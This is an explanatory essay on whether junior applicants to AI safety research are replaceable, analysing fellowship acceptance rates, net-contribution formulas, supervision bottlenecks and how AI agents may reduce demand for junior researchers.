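# Junior applicants and replaceability in AI safety research

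## Entering AI safety research, and what it means to be replaceable

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns the very capable systems that companies are building now or expect to build soon. Part of the field is technical. Alignment researchers look for ways to train a system to pursue the goals its developers intended. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is computing, and evaluation researchers test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks. Control researchers consider that a model may have bad goals, and design monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage it could do. The rest of the field, usually called governance, deals with laws, technical standards and companies' internal policies.

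Since 2022, far more people have wanted to do AI safety research than there have been places for them. A newcomer therefore has reason to wonder whether taking a place achieves anything, if somebody about as good would otherwise have taken it. Writers on career choice call this the problem of replaceability.

### Employers and the size of the field

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other frontier labs, which train the most capable models, employ safety teams with access to unreleased models and a great deal of computing power. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research do technical work and think tanks do policy work, both mostly on grants. Some governments have set up their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models. Universities employ professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students who work on safety, often alongside other topics.

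Governance posts often have requirements that research posts lack. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, notes that work on US policy usually requires living in or near Washington, and EU work usually requires living in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree. Each requirement reduces the number of people who could take the post in an applicant's place. The field also needs people who do no research: operations staff, people who run training programmes, and grantmakers. The same survey counts only a few dozen grantmakers worldwide.

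Nobody keeps a register of the field, and any headcount depends on whether one includes people such as a lab engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, or a doctoral student who spends a third of the week on interpretability. A reasonable guess is that the full-time workforce is in the low thousands. The flow of newcomers is a little easier to estimate. *Talent Constraints* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and that governance fellowships produce a number in the mid-hundreds each year. If the guess about the workforce is roughly right, there are about as many fellows in one year as people already employed in the field. The fellowship figures are also uncertain, because they rest partly on the writer's own unpublished research. A count of graduates also overstates the number of new workers, since some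 people go on to a second fellowship and others leave the field.

### The usual way in

Newcomers often begin with an introductory course, online or through a university group, that takes a few hours a week. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs some of the best known. They then do a part-time project, perhaps through a programme that pairs beginners with an experienced researcher for a few months, mainly so that they have a piece of work to show. Next they do a fellowship, a fixed-length programme, usually of 10 to 24 weeks, in which they do research under a mentor. If things go well, they then get a first job. Some people skip steps, and an experienced engineer may go directly to a lab, but *Talent Constraints* describes fellowships as the default way in for researchers.

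MATS, a nonprofit, runs one of the most prestigious of these programmes. For autumn 2026 it offered ten weeks in Berkeley or London with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations (MATS, 2026). Fellows receive a stipend of $5,000 a month, a further $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. MATS does not require a background in machine learning. It invites technical researchers from other areas who can show strong reasoning, as well as policy professionals with experience in fields such as national security or biosecurity. The application takes an hour or two. Terms like these attract many applicants, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of them.

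MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. A tally across several other programmes also came to about 80%, but *Talent Constraints* cautions that the share across all fellowships is probably lower, particularly for short or remote ones. Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many of those people would have entered the field without the fellowship.

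The route is much less clear for operations staff and other generalists. Fellowships select mainly for research skill, so the people who will run organisations rarely get in, but employers still look for the knowledge of the field that a fellowship gives. *Talent Constraints* concludes that personal connections are probably a generalist's most promising way to a first job.

A newcomer may compete for a place more than once, first as a fellow and later as an employee, and may be much easier to replace in one role than in the other. The person who just misses a fellowship may be nearly indistinguishable from the one who gets it. A year later, that fellow may be the only suitable applicant for a job that needs an unusual mix of skills.

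### The surgeon and the replacement

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the social-impact careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the standard illustration of replaceability in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations appears to have saved 100 people. But if this surgeon had never taken the job, the hospital would probably have hired another, who would have saved many of the same patients. The surgeon's true impact, the difference made by choosing this career, is therefore smaller than the good the surgeon does directly.

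*Replaceability* (2012) works through a similar case over a whole career. Its surgeon performs two life-saving operations a week for 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to age 70, which saves about 4,000 lives. Suppose she tires of the job and retires at 47, when about 2,000 of those lives are still to be saved. Her colleagues take on extra shifts and the hospital recruits a successor, so other surgeons save the 2,000, and almost nothing she would have done directly is lost.

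Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have produced the same value in a role if you had not taken it. The EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time), defines it as the degree to which a role's impact would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. A large difference in impact between you and that candidate therefore means low replaceability in the sense used here, but high replaceability under the Forum's definition.

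In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) applies the idea of replaceability to charity jobs. He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker in a poor country. Such jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turned hers down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who would save nine. By taking the job, Sophie saves only one additional life a week. Later in the paper, MacAskill guesses that about half the benefit of a typical charity job would happen anyway, which would raise Sophie's contribution to five lives a week. The estimate therefore varies fivefold with the assumed quality of the replacement, and neither figure comes from data on actual hiring.

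MacAskill also distinguished three versions of the idea, which 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) lists as the simple view, simplistic replaceability and correct replaceability. On the simple view, your impact is all the good you do in the job. Simplistic replaceability subtracts only the good your replacement would have done in that job. Correct replaceability compares everything that happens if you take the job with everything that happens if you don't, including any effects on other jobs.

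The Sophie calculation is simplistic, though MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the real situation can be much more complicated. Its main omission is what the replacement does if Sophie takes the post. The person who would have saved nine lives a week does something else, which may be worth a great deal or nothing.

### Net contribution in four terms

To put that omission right, take two possible worlds and add up what two people do in each. In one world you take the role and the next-best candidate works elsewhere. In the other the next candidate has the role and you work elsewhere. Subtract the second total from the first, and the result, for a role that somebody would fill anyway, is:

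**Net contribution = your value in the role − the next candidate's value in the role + the next candidate's value elsewhere − your value elsewhere.**

If the role would have stayed empty without you, the next candidate works elsewhere whether or not you take it. Their contribution is the same either way, so the two middle terms cancel, leaving your value in the role minus your value elsewhere.

The answer can vary widely even if the two candidates' performance in the job stays fixed. The table below keeps MacAskill's figures of ten lives a week for Sophie and nine for the replacement, gives Sophie a next-best option worth two, and varies the rest. All the other numbers are invented for illustration.

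| What happens without Sophie | Sophie in role | Next candidate in role | Next candidate elsewhere | Sophie elsewhere | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role filled; the next candidate's other option is very useful | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Role filled; the next candidate's other option is slightly useful | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Role filled; the next candidate's other option has no social value | 10 | 9 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
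| Role stays empty | 10 | n/a | n/a | 2 | 8 |

In the case that comes out at zero, Sophie would save one more life a week than the next candidate in the charity job and also one more outside it, so hiring her instead changes nothing, even though she is better at the job. A person's contribution from taking a job is the runner-up gap, which is the difference in value between the person hired and the next-best available candidate, minus the gap between the same two people in whatever else they would do. If neither applicant for a safety job would do anything of social value without it, the last two terms are zero and the contribution equals the runner-up gap.

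A person with good alternatives can also do harm by taking a job that someone else would do nearly as well. MacAskill's larger argument depends on how much good the person could do elsewhere. Sophie could instead pursue a career that pays $150,000 a year and give away two-thirds of her salary. That would employ two charity workers at $50,000 each, and if each of them saved nine lives a week, her donations would save eighteen.

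An applicant rarely knows whether the role would otherwise stay empty. If *p* is the probability that someone else would fill it, the applicant's expected net contribution is their value in the role, minus their value elsewhere, minus *p* times the difference between the next candidate's value in the role and elsewhere. With the figures in the table's top row and *p* at one half, that is 10 − 2 − 0.5 × (9 − 6), or 6.5 lives a week.

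The displaced candidate may take another job that also had other applicants, displacing a third person, who displaces a fourth. *replaceability with differing priorities* calls this a displacement chain and adds up the difference each swap makes, until someone fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty or leaves this kind of work. So the third term has to be the displaced candidate's net value elsewhere, after counting the effects of the displacements that follow. The same applies to your own alternative in the fourth term. If you turned down one fellowship and took a place on another, someone would lose that place too.

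The people in the chain also have different priorities. Someone who loses a job at a charity that serves several causes may go on to work on animal welfare, which an entrant who cares only about AI would value little. The same post suggests a rough discount: if a tenth of a community puts your cause first, the benefits far down a long chain might count for about a tenth as much to you. This is only a rule of thumb, but it shows that the size of the third term depends on whose priorities are used to measure it.

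Todd's reasons for doubting quick conclusions from replaceability closely match parts of the identity. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, and then the middle terms disappear. The top candidate might be much better than the next, which widens the gap between the first two terms. The displaced person can do good in another organisation, which is the third term. Todd concludes that true impact is less than direct impact by an amount that is generally unknown, and that even half of a large impact is still large.

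In AI safety, the values of these terms are unknown. The number of applicants for each place is relevant to *p* but doesn't settle it, since an organisation may reject them all and leave the post open. When it does hire, the first two terms depend on how much better the chosen person is than the runner-up, and on whether interviews and work tests can tell the two apart. An extra applicant might also lead an employer to create a new job, in which case nobody has to lose a place. The third term depends on whether rejected applicants go to another safety organisation, an ordinary software job, or a lab team that makes models more capable and does little to make them safer.

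## How many people apply for each place, 2022 to 2026

### The MATS record

MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022, the first time it took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The rate rose slightly to 5.7% in summer 2026, when, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 126 of 2,203 applicants received offers.

| MATS round | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
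|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2025 | – | – | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

These rates are not all based on the same group of applicants. For summer 2025, 4.3% is the share of everyone who submitted the first stage of the application, while the share among people who completed every stage was about 7%. The 2026 figure of 5.7% covers everyone who applied, so it should be compared with 4.3%, which means the rate rose by about a third in a year. Comparing it with 7% would wrongly suggest that the rate was still falling. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant's account of applying to seven programmes, reports a secondhand claim that MATS accepted 8% in the winter round between those two summers, but doesn't specify which applicants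 that figure covers.

The summer 2023 rate also depends on who counts as admitted. MATS admitted 69 people to a month of training. Two mentors then made a further cut, and 60 people went on to do research. Counting only those 60 gives a rate of 13%.

Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of applicants grew almost fivefold, while the number accepted nearly doubled. The acceptance rate's biggest fall in percentage points came earlier, from 33% in summer 2022 to 15% in summer 2023.

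An applicant's chances also depended heavily on which mentor they applied to. In summer 2023, individual mentors accepted between 0% and 31% of their applicants, and the mentor at 0% received no application that met their standards. The next winter, MATS reported a range of 2.6% to 33%. In 2026, applicants chose research tracks instead of mentors, at least at first, and could tick several. Of the 1,683 who ticked empirical research (running experiments on AI systems), 107 got an offer (6.4%). Of the 445 who ticked policy and strategy, 17 did (3.8%), and of the 277 who ticked compute infrastructure, 6 did (2.2%). MATS counts a successful applicant under every track they ticked, so these percentages aren't the exact odds of getting into each track.

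### Other fellowships

Pivotal runs a nine-week research fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time. In a post called *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, it estimated its own acceptance rate at roughly 3.5%. A later announcement, Pivotal (2026), put the typical rate at around 3% and gave a range of 1% to 5% for programmes of its kind. At 3%, a cohort of 25 would mean more than 800 applicants.

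MATS therefore accepts a larger share of applicants than Pivotal, though it probably isn't easier to get into. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post that sorts fellowships by how much preparation they call for, puts MATS a level above Pivotal. MATS has a higher acceptance rate mostly because it is larger. If it had made 25 offers in summer 2026, it would have accepted 1.1% of applicants.

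ERA published unusually full figures for its summer 2023 fellowship. It received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject, and accepted 31 people, or 4.9% of applications and 5.6% of applicants. The fellowship covered nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and the two AI subjects drew 294 of the applications (47%). ERA had planned for about 20 fellows but raised the number because so many applications were excellent, partly by letting some people participate remotely. If it had accepted only 20, the acceptance rate would have been 3.2% of applications. yeedrag, a successful applicant to the round two years later, recalls that about 1% of applicants got an offer. If that memory is accurate, ERA became much harder to get into.

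Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Anthropic doesn't give the number of applicants in its call for applications. A fellow who announced their place in late 2025 wrote that the company had chosen 32 people from over 2,000 applications, which would be an acceptance rate of at most 1.6%. Two other well-known fellowships, Astra in Berkeley and LASR Labs in London, don't appear to publish how many people apply.

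SPAR, a part-time, remote and unpaid programme run by the nonprofit Kairos, has been easier to get into. It matches newcomers with mentors for a research project. yeedrag gives an acceptance rate of around 18% for fall 2025. Kairos (2026) reports 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. Many applicants told Kairos that recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had got them interested in AI safety. If the 6,000 are all different people, SPAR will accept more than 8% of them, perhaps half the share it took in fall 2025. But people can apply to several SPAR projects, and if Kairos counted each project application separately, the share of people accepted will be higher.

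A student can do SPAR alongside a degree, while ERA is full-time and in person, so the gap between SPAR's 8% or 18% and ERA's 1% is poor evidence that one programme has a much bigger surplus of good candidates. One commenter on *How to properly reject* objected that it put SPAR and ERA on the same level, and suggested separating part-time unpaid programmes, competitive, paid full-time ones, and a few elite ones above those.

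*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal's figures and the reported figures for Anthropic and ERA fit that finding to within about a percentage point. The survey also found that a few fellowships get thousands of applications for each cohort, but it doesn't show how many programmes accept fewer than 3%, or how large those programmes are.

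The survey's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellows in 2026 doesn't separate large commitments from small ones. If it includes part-time programmes, a single SPAR round of more than 500 people would make up at least a fifth of the total. Someone who works remotely for a few hundred hours during term would then count the same as someone who does four months of full-time research at Anthropic. The survey also found 15 to 20 governance fellowships, at least a few of which left places unfilled despite plenty of applications.

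*Talent Constraints* has only anecdotal evidence about jobs, as opposed to fellowships. Many openings for operations staff and other generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants but can still go unfilled, because almost none of the applicants meet the employer's expectations.

### Why the ratio overstates the surplus

If fellowships accepted 3% of applications on average, 2,000 to 2,500 places would imply between 67,000 and 83,000 applications a year. The true number is probably much lower, since SPAR and MATS are among the largest programmes and both accept more than 3%. The number of applicants is lower still, because many people apply to several programmes.

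yeedrag is an example. Of the seven programmes, SPAR, Astra and ERA made offers, and MATS and another programme, MARS, turned yeedrag down. An internship at a Berkeley research centre hadn't yet decided. LASR invited yeedrag to a final interview, which yeedrag declined after accepting Astra's offer. Each programme had one more applicant to put in its statistics, and the four that didn't make an offer had one more person who didn't get in. Yet yeedrag wasn't left without a place.

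Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,500 people each apply to the same six fellowships, and each fellowship has 100 places. Each fellowship accepts 6.7% of its applicants. There are 600 places altogether, so if nobody can take more than one, 600 of the 1,500 people, or 40%, can get in somewhere. A reader who took 6.7% as the overall rate would wrongly conclude that about 93% of applicants end up with nothing.

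The 40% depends on fellowships refilling the places that people turn down. If each fellowship made 100 offers at random and kept no waiting list, some people would get two or three offers, about 34% would get at least one, and around 90 places would stay empty. If all six made offers to the same 100 people, each person would take one place and turn down five, leaving 500 places empty. Waiting lists would fill the empty places in both cases. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026.

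If every place goes to a different person, the share of people who get a place equals the acceptance rate multiplied by the average number of applications per person. At a 3% acceptance rate, 18% of people get in if they average six applications each, and 6% if they average two. The average is hard to guess, and yeedrag's seven applications may well be above it, since people with a good chance have more reason to keep applying. The formula also somewhat overstates the share who get in, because some people do a second fellowship and take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone new.

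SPAR has data on what happens when people apply more than once within a single programme. Each project's mentor judges applications separately, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the share of people who got into any project in fall 2025:

| Projects applied to | Accepted by at least one |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

People who applied to more projects were more likely to get in, but the improvement was smaller than it would have been if each application had an independent chance of success. Using the middle of each band, if one and a half applications give a 13% chance, four should give about 31% and eight about 52%. The actual figures were 20% and 33%. Probably some people are unlikely to get into any project, however many they try. People who apply to eight projects may also put less work into each application, or choose some that don't suit them. In either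 case, treating the six fellowships in the invented example as six independent chances would overstate a typical applicant's prospects.

Applications are also concentrated on a few projects. The most popular SPAR project that season received 249 applications and the least popular received five. If each took two people, their acceptance rates would be 0.8% and 40%. SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants overall.

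Many applications are also weak. Kairos says that a lot more of SPAR's applications now seem to be of lower quality, and that the number of high-quality ones has also grown, but more slowly. *How to properly reject* divides rejected fellowship applicants into several groups. Some are near misses, who would have got in if there had been more places. Others need more training first, or, like a policy specialist who applies to a technical fellowship, have chosen the wrong sort of programme. Some are so experienced that they should be applying for jobs instead. The rest are long shots who might not be suited to the work even after training. Only the near misses, and perhaps some of the overqualified, could do about as well as the people who got in.

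The post doesn't estimate the size of these groups, but MATS provides some evidence. Its first screen in summer 2026 removed just under 10% of applicants for clearly falling short of a minimum standard. Most applicants therefore met this low standard, but that doesn't mean they were ready for the fellowship.

Weak applicants also make up a growing share of the pool over time, because people who get a place mostly stop applying, at least for a while, while those who don't can apply again next season. Someone rejected by five programmes in each of two years adds ten rejections to the statistics. Some repeat applicants are not weak, however, and only narrowly missed a place.

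Applying takes little effort compared with what the applicant stands to gain. Pivotal has shortened its main form so that most people can finish it in under an hour. yeedrag advises spending time on the MATS application because most of the answers can be reused in other applications with a little editing. Astra accepted the same coding test score and references as MATS.

Pivotal's post on its 3.5% acceptance rate calculates whether applying is worth the time. One example is a fictional undergraduate who values an hour at £20 and thinks the chance of success is 2%. The fellowship would be worth £15,500 to this student, including £8,000 for career benefits and doing good. Without it, the student would earn £3,000 from part-time work, so the gain from getting in is £12,500, and a 2% chance of that is worth £250. The post adds £10 for what a person learns by applying and subtracts £80 for four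 hours' work. That leaves £180, so the student should apply. With the same numbers, applying would be worthwhile even with a 0.6% chance.

If many people reason this way, a fellowship will keep attracting applicants until the weakest have almost no chance. A commenter on the post suspected that this already happens, and that a small number of people have a very good chance of getting in while most have almost none. If so, few applicants have a chance close to the 3.5% average.

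Low rates can also put people off. Pivotal wrote the post partly because it feared that very promising candidates would see 3.5% and not apply. The count of applicants leaves these people out, so in this respect the ratio understates how many capable people would like a place. There is no good way to count them, but given how fast applications have grown, they are unlikely to outnumber the duplicate and unsuitable applications.

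### How fast places have grown

The number of places has also risen quickly. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and had 129 alumni after seven cohorts. MATS had 60 researchers in its summer 2023 cohort. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's cohort as the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows, from 15 three years earlier, though some mentors now supervise as a group.

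In 2026, MATS also added an autumn cohort to its summer and winter ones. If each cohort had 120 fellows, MATS would train 360 people a year, about three times as many as in its summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts combined.

SPAR has grown even faster. In an earlier round, it had more than 80 projects and planned to accept over 200 people. By spring 2026, it had more than 130 projects, and Kairos expects well over 500 participants in the following round. Kairos says SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, and credits a strategy of running programmes that cost little per additional participant. Kairos has raised $50 million for the next two years and will spend some of it on expanding SPAR and on staff to support SPAR's less experienced mentors.

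Programmes could sometimes have grown faster. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers offered to be MATS mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to accept only about 80 fellows. A shortage of willing mentors was therefore not the only limit on places that winter, although MATS may not have wanted all 87.

A new place doesn't always go to someone who would otherwise have missed out. If MATS adds a place, it may go to a person who would have gone to Pivotal. If Pivotal then takes the next person on its list, one more newcomer gets in. If Pivotal thinks nobody else is good enough, it leaves its place empty and the total number of participants doesn't change.

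### Whether the bar has risen

More applicants for each place should mean that the last person admitted is better than before, but people who run fellowships disagree about whether this has happened.

Replying to a comment on Pivotal's 3.5% post, the post's author guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed about the same for roughly two years, because the number of places had grown along with interest. The author thought the best applicants had probably become more exceptional, but that the standard for the last person admitted had hardly changed. The commenter, who was thinking of applying, had the impression that fellowships were getting more competitive every year.

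MATS only partly fits Pivotal's account. Its rate rose between summer 2025 and summer 2026, but it had fallen by about two-thirds since the winter of 2023–24. Pivotal's account also predates the rise in SPAR's applications from 2,400 to 6,000, which was much faster than the number of SPAR places can have grown.

Even a large fall in the acceptance rate doesn't prove that the bar went up, because most of the additional applicants may be weak. Suppose a fellowship has 460 applicants for 70 places, and 140 of the applicants are good enough to do well. It accepts 15% of all applicants and half of the good ones. A few years later, it has 2,200 applicants for 130 places, and 260 of them are good. It now accepts only 6% of all applicants but still half of the good ones, so the last person admitted is probably about as strong as before. If the number of good applicants had instead grown as fast as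 the total, there would be about 670 of them. The fellowship could accept only about one in five of those, and the bar would rise a lot. These numbers are invented, but the totals are close to the real ones for MATS in 2023 and 2026. Kairos says that good applications to SPAR are increasing but bad ones are increasing faster, which suggests that the real change is somewhere between these two cases.

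People at MATS say that its bar has risen with every cohort since 2022. They point to better ratings from mentors, more success in finding jobs and higher scores on a coding test. A critic who had met many of the fellows said that the typical fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of the programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS staff rejected that last claim, but agreed that more of their mentors now care mainly about skill at running machine learning experiments, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy.

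Both sides could be partly right, since they have different skills in mind. The bar for running experiments may have risen while the bar for thinking about risk fell. The mentors' ratings are weak evidence either way, because MATS has changed and enlarged its group of mentors, and new mentors who want good programmers will rate them highly. Coding scores are easier to compare over time, but they measure only one of the things a researcher needs.

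*Talent Constraints* reports that many fellowships tend to accept fewer people than they have capacity for, even with acceptance rates below 3%. More applications to such a programme might fill empty places without raising the standard for admission, and a newcomer who is good enough to get in doesn't take anyone else's place.

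## Why organisations report shortages while junior applicants queue

An organisation with money and hundreds of applicants can still have an empty post if it lacks people who can direct new staff. New researchers need a more experienced person to help choose a question, to notice when an experiment can't answer it, and to say when to give up on an idea. Each senior researcher can do this for only a few people at a time. The field's supervision capacity is the number of junior researchers that the available senior people can direct well, and a rise in applications doesn't increase it in the short run.

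### The cost of a junior hire

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senior researcher produces eight units of useful work in a 48-week year and a new junior produces one. If helping the junior takes six weeks of the senior's time, the team loses one unit of the senior's work and gains one of the junior's. It is no better off, even if a donor pays the junior's whole salary. If the junior produces the same amount but needs only two weeks of help, the team gains two-thirds of a unit overall. If the junior needs nine weeks, the team loses half a unit overall.

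A team like this badly needs research done, yet it should turn away most juniors and look for the few who can work with little help. The calculation leaves out how much a junior may improve in later years, which is the main reason to train anyone. But the organisation that pays for the training may not benefit, because another employer can hire the person once they are good.

The same demands on senior staff's time explain why managers can value their current staff very highly and still not want to hire. When a manager considers a junior colleague indispensable, senior staff have already spent the time needed to find and train that person. They would have to spend as much again on someone new, who might not work out.

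### The MATS interviews

The best evidence that supervision is the limit comes from interviews that John Teichman of MATS held in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from frontier labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, grantmaking bodies and governments. Teichman concluded that technical organisations are mainly short of senior people who can supervise and mentor. Money doesn't solve this, because mentoring gets worse once a senior researcher takes on too many juniors. Organisations therefore look for people who can set their own research agenda and contribute straight away.

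They also want strong evidence that a candidate is like that, since a hire who turns out to need close direction takes time that nobody can spare. They trust their own experience of working with the person, or that of a colleague they trust, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship helps because a known researcher can watch a newcomer work for several months. Some interviewees thought three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them try out four or five times as many people.

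Some larger organisations had people who could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. The labs also have safety jobs that outsiders can hardly train for. Engineers in these jobs build safety methods into products, and have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

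MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly on an agenda someone else set. Connectors come up with new research directions. Amplifiers make other people more productive, for instance by managing projects or teams. The types come from an earlier round of interviews, which MATS published in 2024 as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. In that report, the labs' safety teams and organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators most, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. One would expect this if supervision is the limit, because a founder can direct a handful of people but a team of 20 needs managers.

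By late 2025 technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers was growing. Connectors had been less in demand because, as Teichman put it in a reply to a reader, most organisations have one Connector, the founder, and everyone else iterates. Connectors are also the hardest type to train. *Talent Needs* describes years of study and debate as their usual preparation, whereas technical work and experience on the job can produce Iterators and Amplifiers.

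Teichman calls the study a synthesis of impressions, and it does not include counts of how many interviewees held each view. MATS chose the organisations, and few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also raises money for its own fellowship, so the conclusion that employers rely on fellowships suits it. The finding that employers will soon want fewer junior researchers is somewhat more credible because MATS has no such reason to favour it.

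### Shortages by type of role

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviews the field role by role and finds that nearly all the shortages are of people with rare combinations of skills. In technical research, research managers, who keep other people's projects on course, are among the hardest to find. They don't have to be outstanding researchers, so some people now competing for research posts could do more good by managing. Security specialists are scarce too. Nearly half the lab jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board were for people with security skills, but very few programmes teach those skills to people who want to work on AI safety.

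The evidence about governance is more limited. Zurek cites unpublished data pointing to a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and policy. The MATS interviewees similarly complained that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how a policy gets made. Much of this knowledge comes only from working in government, so having many bright graduates apply does little to relieve the shortage.

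Organisations can usually hire from outside the field for operations jobs in finance or law, but they want people who already know the field to run fellowships or manage researchers' careers. Hundreds may apply for jobs that need this knowledge, and almost none prove suitable. Senior posts are even harder to fill. Zurek describes a market of juniors who care about the mission and experienced managers who don't. A nonprofit that can't find a head of operations may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise afford, so one unfilled senior post can prevent several junior ones from opening.

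Some of this scarcity may come from employers' habits. Zurek wrote that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders (people who recruit, train and connect others in a field) outside the AI safety community. A commenter objected that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people who do similar work. Zurek replied that such people exist, but that there is no obvious group or job title through which to find them. Organisations could reduce this problem by looking harder, but they would also need to trust the people they found, and employers put a lot of weight on references from people they know.

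Grantmaking is a partial exception to the rule that employers want experience. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has hired people straight out of graduate school. One grantmaker told Zurek that experienced candidates from outside the community don't always turn out well, and that it is often better to hire someone young who shares the funder's aims and give them time to learn. The field's few dozen grantmakers give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year and miss promising projects for lack of time, even though their teams have grown quickly. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. Zurek guesses that they couldn't grow much faster without losing quality.

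For leaders and founders, *Talent Constraints* found anecdotes of long searches but no solid evidence of a shortage.

Fellowships that leave places unfilled fit the same pattern. A programme may have money and desks for 30 fellows, but if its mentors think only 24 applicants are worth their time, it does better to admit 24. Zurek thinks unfilled governance places may mean that too few applicants met the basic requirements. Places could also go unfilled because reviewers with a few minutes for each application overlook people who would have done well.

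Zurek had been in the field for four months when the review came out. Zurek warns that much of it relies on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS. The review's account of the supervision shortage cites Teichman's interviews, so the two sources are not independent. But Zurek reports that research by BlueDot, the course provider, also found a need for senior researchers.

### How many places supervisors can open

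If supervisors set the limit, a simple formula gives the number of junior places that open each year:

**Places opening per year = supervisors × juniors per supervisor ÷ years spent as a junior.**

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the field has 300 supervisors, each directs three juniors, and a junior needs direction for three years. The field then has 900 junior places, and 300 of them open each year as a third of the juniors finish. If 2,000 people completed fellowships that year and all wanted one of these jobs, 15% would get one. If 4,000 did, 7.5% would get one, and the field would have the same number of junior researchers.

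Changing the other numbers does make a difference. If each supervisor took four juniors, 400 places would open each year. If juniors needed direction for only two years, 450 would open. Organisations therefore have a reason to prefer people who can soon work alone, as each of them frees a place sooner.

The number of supervisors can also grow, because some juniors become supervisors. The table starts from the same 300 supervisors and 900 juniors, and assumes that 5% of supervisors leave each year and that each new supervisor immediately takes on three juniors. The last column is the number of places that finishing juniors vacate, plus those that new supervisors add, minus those lost when supervisors leave.

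| Finishing juniors who become supervisors | Supervisors after six years | Places opening per year, six-year average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 221 | 239 |
| 5% | 300 | 300 |
| 10% | 392 | 367 |
| 20% | 612 | 520 |

If 5% of juniors go on to supervise, promotions only replace the supervisors who leave, while at 20% the number of supervisors doubles in six years. This share therefore has a large but slow effect on how many newcomers the field can take later. Somebody hired at the end of the first year doesn't supervise anyone until the end of the fourth, and all the new supervisors before then already had junior jobs when the six years began.

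Fellowships can grow faster than this because they take less of each mentor's time. A researcher who couldn't manage another employee all year may be willing to meet a fellow weekly for three months. But when the fellowship ends, the fellow needs a job with year-round supervision. Expanding fellowships without adding supervisors therefore mostly shifts the queue from fellowships to jobs.

### How AI agents change the demand for juniors

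The formula assumes that organisations would hire as many juniors as they could supervise. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code and running experiments with little help, may make that untrue. Some lab teams told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that agents now build entire software features. Senior engineers get much more out of these tools than junior ones because they notice bad design in an agent's code and tell the agent what to fix. Juniors often accept the badly designed code, and someone then has to rewrite it.

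The interviewees expected less demand for junior technical execution within two to five years, and more demand for research judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years. Teichman later added that labs still want Iterators, but prefer those with exceptional research taste (a good sense of which problems to work on) because they expect automation to largely replace Iterators' skills in a few years.

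Employers often misjudge their future needs, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS hadn't formally checked. A good deal of evidence has come out since the interviews, though, and it supports the forecast on technical execution. In July 2026 The Information reported from a conference that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, and that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce.

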